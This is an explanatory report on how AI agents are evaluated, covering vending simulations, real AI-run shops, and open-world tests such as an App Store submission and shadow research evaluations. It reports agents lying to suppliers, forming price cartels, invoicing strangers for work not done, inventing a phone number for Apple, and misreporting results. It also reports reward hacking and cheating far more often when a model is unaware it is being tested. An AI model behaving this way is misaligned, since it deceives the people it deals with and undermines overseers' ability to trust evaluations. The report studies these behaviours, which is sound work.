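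The tracker's data give some support to both sides. Across the 15 agents, the overall reliability score has a correlation of 0.92 with the success rate, so it ranks them in nearly the same order. Most of this correlation comes from the Brier score, which has a correlation of 0.93 with success. An agent that always reports 90% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time and 0.43 if it succeeds 30% of the time, although in both cases its confidence gives no indication of which tasks it will fail. Consistency and robustness have correlations with success of only 0.54 and 0.31. An evaluator looking for incremental validity should therefore start with the separate metrics.

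The separate metrics can show differences between agents with similar success rates. Two agents on the tracker succeeded 79.0% and 80.0% of the time. The first broke a rule in about 6% of runs, compared with about 1% for the second, but it was better at telling its successes from its failures (0.66 to 0.54).

### Comparing the scores with failures in use

No one has yet tested whether the twelve metrics predict later failures. Looking back at three known incidents, Rabanser and colleagues argue that a severity check could have warned of Replit's coding agent deleting a live database despite instructions not to, a compliance check of OpenAI's Operator making a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a calibration check of a New York City chatbot giving businesses illegal advice. But they chose the metrics for each incident knowing what had gone wrong, and they didn't run them on those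 systems.

OpenAI made a similar comparison with different measures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies and, later, in the new model's real conversations. Over three releases, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

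Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including how tools behaved. They estimate that with an exact copy of the real environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

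## An AI running a shop, in simulation and in reality

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts against large numbers of real conversations. A shop takes months to produce one profit figure, so there is much less evidence on whether a simulated business predicts a real one. Most of that evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. It built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench and then set up real shops, some of them with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

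### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original simulation. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day for its vending machine. To earn money, it has to find products, order them from wholesalers by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

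GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula simulates the customers. It gives each product a reference price, a normal sales volume and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, with an elasticity of –1.5. If the agent charges 10% more, sales fall by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The program then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and choice of products, and adds random noise.

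The score is the agent's final wealth, which includes cash, uncollected money in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, played once. These are some of the results:

| Player | Average final wealth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
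| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |

Sonnet's worst result is only $24 below its starting money, because a business that does nothing loses $2 a day. Final wealth is therefore a poor measure of how badly a run went.

The collapses usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a wholesaler's email. They came later in the day, so its order to stock the machine failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, in one run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Haiku threatened a supplier that had delivered, and eventually gave it one second to pay $30,926.50. In another run, o3-mini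 spent about 1,300 messages typing commands as ordinary text instead of running them. These agents noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, as Grok often did in Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks.

Full memory doesn't seem to explain the collapses. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

### Dishonest suppliers and a full year of trading

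In the newer version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is now only the final bank balance. The old score also counted stock, which made up much of the total in Sonnet's richest run because the agent kept ordering new products when it should have used what it had in storage.

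Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported scores for three new models and described how they and some earlier models behaved. Some of this behaviour occurred in the Arena, a variant in which several agents run competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
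| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

GPT-6 Sol earned 93% of Astra's score at about an eighth of the computing cost. A company that chose by score and cost would probably pick Sol, which lies to its suppliers. Lying can raise the score. For example, Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda, but told another it was paying $1.00 and got it to match the false price. A real supplier might find out and stop selling to the agent.

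Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, ranked 12th in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model identified the test and recalled the customer formula from the paper. The model treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It was partly right, since the simulation does contain such traps. But its low score may reflect how it behaves when it has identified a test, and it might run a real shop more boldly.

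### Claude's shop in the office

In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and chatted with customers, while people from Andon Labs stocked the fridge and secretly acted as its wholesaler.

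The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. After one of them jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On March 31, it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and when staff objected, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team.

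Other real shops were no more successful at the time. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help, and that they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that business improved in the second phase. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened machines in New York and London. New tools showed it what each item had cost and let it collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as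 it refused them.

People could still talk the agents into bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another time, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive.

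Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both the old and the new setup. According to Futurism, the newsroom's machine started with $1,000, and the agent went broke after buying items that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

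### Luna's shop

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) compares the shop to a boutique with mediocre home decor.

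In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed and carried out the decision.

Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely. In the latest report, from September, Slashdot relays a local journalist's account that the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. One visit can't show how busy a shop usually is, but the shop was clearly unprofitable five months after opening. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs.

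Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a busy first two weeks. That doesn't show whether the café makes a profit, and some customers may have come out of curiosity.

### Did the simulation predict the real failures?

Andon Labs published the original simulation before Claudius opened its shop, so the failures it showed can count as predictions:

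| Failure in the real shops | Did the original simulation show it? |
|---|---|
| Acting on invented facts, such as a payment account | Something similar: agents acted on deliveries that hadn't arrived |
| Sending alarmed messages to outsiders | Yes: emails to the FBI and threats to a supplier |
| Setting prices too low | Yes: GPT-4o mini outsold the person but earned less |
| Forgetting its own decisions | Partly: some agents forgot their orders |
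| Giving in to customers who ask for discounts or gifts | No |
| Agreeing to illegal contracts or wages | No |
| Mismanaging staff | No |
| Having almost no customers | No: the formula gave every product a normal sales volume |

The simulation predicted the agents' confusion quite well, but not their gullibility. It modeled customers with a formula, so they couldn't persuade the agent to do anything. This is a serious omission, since persuasive customers did much of the damage in the office and the newsroom.

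Andon Labs added hostile suppliers and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2 because of what it had learned from its real machines. These additions make the test more realistic, but because they were based on the real shops, the resemblance doesn't show that the test can predict what happens in them. The list of changes doesn't include customers who invent a vote or coax the agent into giving away its stock.

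Agents running a real shop gave customers too much. In the simulation, the newest models seem to make the opposite mistake, with Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refusing refunds. This may come from differences between the models or from the simulation's instructions, which tell the agent it will be judged only on its bank balance.

Profits are even harder to compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the original paper most similar to Sonnet 3.7, gained $1,718 on average in the simulation, whereas Sonnet 3.7 lost money in the office. Newer models did better in both settings. But the second phase of Project Vend changed the models, tools and procedures together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement in the office came from the models. Project Vend also tested only three models, which would rank the same way in both settings by chance one time in six.

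The three Claude models in the top ten of the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard ended the simulated year with between $8,000 and $11,200 on average, while Luna, which also runs on Claude models, lost money running a real shop. However, a shop has to pay rent and wages, while the simulated vending machine costs $2 a day.

The comparison therefore rests on a handful of machines, one shop and one café, all of which Andon Labs helped to run. The real profits also depended on human help. In the second phase, for example, Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase, so its results may be better than it would have achieved alone.

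### Average profit and the risk of ruin

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation as a test of reliability over long periods. Its main score, an average over several runs, can't show how reliable an agent is. Here are invented profits for two agents that each run the business for a year, five times:

| Run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,800 | $4,900 |
| 2 | $3,900 | $5,000 |
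| 3 | $4,000 | –$500 (bankrupt) |
| 4 | $4,100 | $5,200 |
| 5 | $4,200 | $5,400 |
| Average | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Agent A keeps some cash in reserve and buys from two suppliers. Agent B puts nearly all its money into large orders from the cheapest supplier. This saves money in most years, but in the third run the supplier fails after taking B's payment, and B can't pay its fees.

In the simulation, B can lose only the $500 it started with. A real business that fails may still owe rent, wages and suppliers' bills. If these debts came to $20,000, B's average profit over the five runs would be zero.

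The average also treats the runs as separate businesses, each starting with a fresh $500. A company with one shop has to live through the years in sequence, and if it goes bankrupt in the second year it can't earn anything in the third. With a 20% risk each year, the chance that B survives five years is

$$0.8^5 = 0.33$$

For the same reason, an agent with B's risk would avoid bankruptcy in a third of five-run tests. If its years without bankruptcy went as in the table, it would average about $5,100 in those tests and look clearly better than A.

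In a milder case from the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average wealth was more than twice o3-mini's, but o3-mini increased its wealth in four of its five runs and Sonnet in three. The difference of one run could easily be luck.

Luck also affects the ranking of the newest models. Opus 5's average was only $245 higher than Opus 4.7's, while Andon Labs gives a spread of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7. Giving every agent the same supplier failures and the same random variation in demand would remove some of this luck.

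Several other measures would separate A from B. The simplest are the share of runs that end in bankruptcy and the result of the worst run. A tester could also record the lowest cash reserve during each run, measured in days of fixed costs, and the largest fall in wealth from an earlier peak. These last two could reveal B's risk even in years when its supplier survives.

The leaderboard can also show the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five final balances. A's geometric mean would be about $4,500, but B's would be zero because one of its balances is zero. This measure penalises bankruptcy heavily, but an agent that went bankrupt in every run would also score zero.

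Even these measures don't show whether the agent anticipated the danger. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark with several vending sites, points out that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A tester could measure foresight by checking whether the agent had found a second supplier before the first one failed.

### When doing nothing wins

Profit can also favour an agent that barely tries. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a successor that uses real money, three models each founded five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that each business started with $1,000, and that the agents got no human help and weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. The results came out in December 2026:

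| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. An agent that left its money in the bank would have beaten all three. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Astra calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. The test lasted only 77 hours, which is short for a new business that has to pay for advertising before it sells anything.

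In a similar test with $300 per agent, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) found that no model earned any revenue. One model, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight. Another, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices. Revenue doesn't distinguish between these two failures, and the attempted fraud would have counted as income if the strangers had paid.

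A tester could learn more by mixing good offers with bad ones, as the proposed dungeon test mixes harmless and poisonous regions, and counting how many of each the agent accepts. Project Vend happened to include one of each. Claudius agreed to sell tungsten cubes below cost, but when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

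## Long real-world tasks run once or a few times

The shop in Anthropic's office is an example of what Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call an open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent a long, messy task, let people step in when an irrelevant obstacle blocks it, and then study in detail what it did. Five criteria distinguish these tests from ordinary benchmarks:

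| Criterion | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sealed-off copy of the environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | Many | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | People may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
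| Method of evaluation | One score over many runs | Close reading of the agent's logs |

No single criterion decides whether an evaluation counts as open-world. When Anthropic had Claude build a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), the agents worked in a sealed-off environment. Kapoor and colleagues still count this as an open-world evaluation because it was a single long task that people assessed in detail. They exclude Anthropic's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser because its main purpose was to get the flaws fixed.

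### How benchmarks can err in both directions

Benchmarks can make agents look better than they are. If a task is precise enough for a program to grade, developers can also train agents on it. Work that passes may also not be good enough to use. Kapoor and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark.

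Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent that could otherwise do the whole job may fail because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In a test with one task, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, but this isn't practical with hundreds of tasks. Large benchmarks can also be too expensive. If each run costs $1,000, a benchmark with 200 tasks and five runs of each would cost $1 million per agent.

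Most benchmarks measure average performance, whereas open-world evaluations look for the upper bound, meaning the best an agent can do with a large budget and help around incidental obstacles. Suppose an agent manages to publish an app in 5% of its attempts. Its average is poor, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

If 5% of attempts produce a published app and each attempt costs $25, each published app would cost $500 on average. A company that needs one app by Friday should look at the 5% success rate, while an app store worried about spam should look at the $500 cost. GPT-6 Astra's win at NetHack, which would have been hard to predict from its leaderboard scores, is a real example of this difference.

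Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026. Almost all lacked at least one basic element, such as a clear statement of what they measured, a record of human help or public logs. The compiler, which cost about $20,000, shows why evaluations need to state clearly what they measure. It could compile the Linux kernel, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from the standard compiler with its optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts compared it with what agents could do before and critics compared it with professional software, so they reached opposite conclusions.

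### An app taken through Apple's review

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such tests regularly and keep better records. In the first experiment, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. The agent had to sign the app with the right certificates, prepare screenshots, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and respond to the reviewers.

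The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a harness that can use a browser and work for days. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Gmail, Apple and the code-hosting site GitHub. The main criterion was whether the app was published. The researchers also counted how often a person had to step in, separating unavoidable interventions from those that reflected a weakness in the agent.

The researchers fixed several setup problems exposed by two dry runs, which stopped before submission to avoid adding to Apple's queue. Preparation took about eight hours of human work and $50. In the main run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, posted the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

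The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on development and submission. The agent spent the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, it began handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes without being told to, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Checking less often would also have saved much of the money, so $25 is a better guide to the cost per app for someone publishing hundreds.

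People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules, such as a ban on automated clicks in certain security dialogs, or to a crash in OpenClaw. Only one was avoidable, when the agent couldn't find the login details the researchers had provided for its Apple account. After asking for help, it found a stored key and used that to continue. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the software rather than the agent was a judgment call.

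Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections, so the run doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. Unexpected events can happen on a live platform, but a single run may not include any.

### Two verdicts on the same run

Apple's form also asked for a phone number. The agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction, and told nobody. The researchers discovered this only when they read the logs. Judged by task success, the run went almost perfectly, but judged by how the agent handled risk, it looks different:

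| What the agent did | Effect on measured success | Handling of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Got the app published | Met the main criterion | Says little either way |
| Asked for help with the missing login details | Counted as an avoidable intervention | Good, since it didn't guess |
| Invented a phone number | None | Bad, since it gave Apple false information |
| Left in a sound switch that does nothing | None | A minor defect that it failed to catch |

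Counting avoidable interventions can discourage caution. Asking about the login details counted against the agent, but inventing a phone number didn't. The agent knew the researchers would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. A fairer measure would also count the times an agent should have asked and didn't.

The invented number probably did no harm. But if thousands of apps carried false contact details, Apple couldn't call the developer when one of them turned out to be dangerous. The researchers' precautions included an isolated virtual machine, daily checks and a person's approval before release. None of these would have caught the false number before it reached Apple, which is one reason Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first in real time.

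### The warning about app spam

Kapoor and colleagues notified Apple four weeks before publishing their results, and warned that app stores should prepare for spam from agents that submit apps at scale. Some evidence on that warning now comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which estimates that about 600,000 new apps appeared in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 alone (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the first-half figure was double that of a year earlier, but that downloads grew by only 2%.

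In June, Apple was receiving more than 1,000 App Store submissions an hour, according to *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026). This is nearly eight times the rate at which new apps appeared, so it presumably includes updates and rejected apps. Apple was also removing low-value apps that month, according to *Apple clears the clutter out of the App Store* (Hardy, 2026). By October, some reviews that normally took one or two days were taking several weeks, game developers say in *App Store review times are being dragged down* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026).

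The surge in apps fits the warning but doesn't confirm its most specific part, that agents would submit the apps themselves. The totals would also include any app that AI wrote but a person submitted by hand. The growth also started before the experiment, with a 30% rise in 2025. The developers noticed no similar slowdown at Google's app store, so the number of AI-made apps may not be the only cause of Apple's delays. To check the warning properly, Apple would have to estimate how many submissions involve no human.

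Programming benchmarks already suggested that AI would make apps much easier to write. The experiment also suggested that the paperwork would not be an obstacle for agents for long. This was useful to know early, even though one run couldn't show how many people would use agents this way or how soon.

### Shadow evaluations of AI research

The second CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), introduced a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the main question of a good research paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

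The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. But when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly.

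Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw and had $3,000 for its own use of the model, plus separate credits for experiments. People repaired a software fault, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). They found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing hard to follow. Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

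The agents did all the engineering, though. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Both graders found their first ideas reasonable and some of their minor findings interesting. Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons why the papers still failed:

- Poor judgment of what counts as publishable. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated weak negative results as findings.
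- Uncreative responses to criticism. When reviews found fundamental flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- Little backtracking. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never started afresh.
- Poor use of resources. Both spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
- Forgotten instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

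The second of these is a failure of risk management as well as of research. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, including the hand-picked traits in the personality paper. The agents had time to act on these warnings, but both gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, however, these cases don't show whether the stricter reviewer could recognise a good one.

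As a check, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. The model also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution, though it found a dataset with real changes, whereas the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The result makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. But "poor use of resources" must be a broad category to cover both agents, and a broad category of failure is easier to reproduce.

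### How far to trust the rejections

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers released the reviews and, where the original paper was already public, the logs for others to check. More fundamentally, the study had no human comparison. The original authors had months, and a skilled researcher with only six days might also have had their paper rejected.

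Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The best agents achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. The test measures improvement numerically, so it doesn't rely on graders who might dislike AI-written papers, but it compares agents with only one human invention. *Into the Unknown* (2026) extends the idea to 15 open problems, each based on follow-up work that the original paper's author proposed. It grades the integrity of the work separately from progress on the problem, so a good result can't hide misconduct.

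CRUX doesn't appear to have published a third study yet. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the research test with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, all of which already have successors. Their results so far come from two mid-2026 models, and newer ones may do better.

### What the researchers expected

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's collaborators predicted what would happen. They knew the setup but not the research questions. One skipped some of the questions.

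| Possible outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least a "weak accept" | 30% chance (median) | No |
| Some findings that interest the original authors | 60% chance (median) | Yes |
| Shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't take | Expected by 10 of 12 | Yes |
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | Expected by 9 of 11 | No |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | Expected by 7 of 11 | Yes |
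| Cherry-picked results | Expected by 7 of 11 | None found |
| A catastrophic action | Expected by 2 of 11 | No |

Most of the forecasters, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, correctly expected poor research but were too pessimistic about the engineering and about honesty. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. However, one agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among its project files. The forecasters' errors suggest that even a single run can correct expert opinion, although two papers are too few to measure how accurate they are.

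### The limits of a single run

One success in one attempt proves that the task is possible, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Two rejections in two attempts are compatible, at the same confidence level, with an acceptance rate as high as 84%. Grades and logs provide more information than these counts. For example, a paper that scores 1 out of 6 was far from acceptance.

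For the same reason, such tests can hardly rank agents. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%. If each tries once, there is a 58% chance that both succeed or both fail, and a 6% chance that only the weaker agent succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues concede this and recommend reporting success rates per dollar, or over many attempts, where researchers can afford it.

Human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. In one surveyed evaluation, two agents tried to train a neural network to work like a general-purpose computer. Without help, both failed and cheated. With guidance from people, one succeeded. Both results are informative, but reporting only the success would overstate what the agent can do by itself.

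Nobody can repeat these tests exactly, because the world changes between runs. Later agents may find the published logs of the app experiment online and follow them. The App Store has also changed. If review now took three weeks, checking for a reply would cost about $1,500, even at the $3 an hour the agent eventually reached.

Reading the logs is the method's main strength, but also its bottleneck. The CRUX team spent more than a hundred hours on the research agents' logs, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Logs of long tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens. Researchers therefore rely partly on AI to search the logs, and both the researchers and the AI may miss something. If nobody had found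 an invented phone number, for example, the agent's record would have looked spotless. Publishing logs helps because others can look for what the first readers missed. *Transect* (2026), a paper on how to examine long agent runs, uses data from the shadow evaluations as its case study.

### Telling the agent about the test

In both CRUX studies, the researchers told the agents they were being tested. Capable models often work this out anyway, and later ones may have read about CRUX. Telling the agents also let the researchers explain what help they could ask for. Their main argument is that knowing about the test isn't enough to let an agent publish an app, so success still demonstrates the ability.

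The argument is weaker when the agent fails. Claude Fable 5.2 may have done poorly in the vending simulation because it recognised the test and traded too cautiously. In the shadow evaluations, the agents knew they had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them to write up a negative result when they had nothing better.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change the conduct the test is meant to measure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but a company that relied on the 7% figure would have underestimated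 how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the added sentence by a factor of almost five.

Leaving out the announcement doesn't solve the problem, since a model may still recognise the test. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during its own audits of the model's behaviour. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. Anthropic said little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse.

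When an agent knows about the test, its good behavior is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Bad behavior is more informative, because the agent misbehaved even though it knew people might be watching. The invented phone number is an example, although the researchers' rule about avoidable help may have prompted it. They could check by repeating the run without that rule and seeing whether the agent asks for a number.

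## Forecasting success on tasks an agent has not yet tried

The twelve people who predicted the results of the CRUX research test relied on their own judgment. Other researchers have built methods that automatically turn test results into forecasts, given as probabilities or rates that anyone can later check against what happened.

These methods make three kinds of forecast that are easy to confuse. If an agent books single airline tickets well, a new-task forecast estimates whether it can use the same website to book a trip for nine people, which it has never tried. A changed-environment forecast estimates whether it can still book single tickets after the airline redesigns the site. A future-agent forecast estimates whether next year's agents will complete bookings that today's agents can't. A method can be good at one kind of forecast and poor at the others.

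### Matching abilities to demands

An average score doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. The amount of work has its own scale because ten easy sums leave more room for error than one but need no more mathematical skill.

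GPT-4o rates each question's demands on each scale from 0 to 5 or above, using a written guide with examples for every level. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3.

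Here is an invented example with two scales. An agent has an ability of 4 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning. Its margin on a scale is its ability minus the demand, and a simple rule bases the forecast on the smaller margin $m$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

| Question | Knowledge demand | Reasoning demand | Smaller margin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the airline's rule on overweight bags? | 3 | 1 | 1 (knowledge) | 73% |
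| Which of two visa rules applies to this passenger? | 4 | 2 | 0 (knowledge) | 50% |
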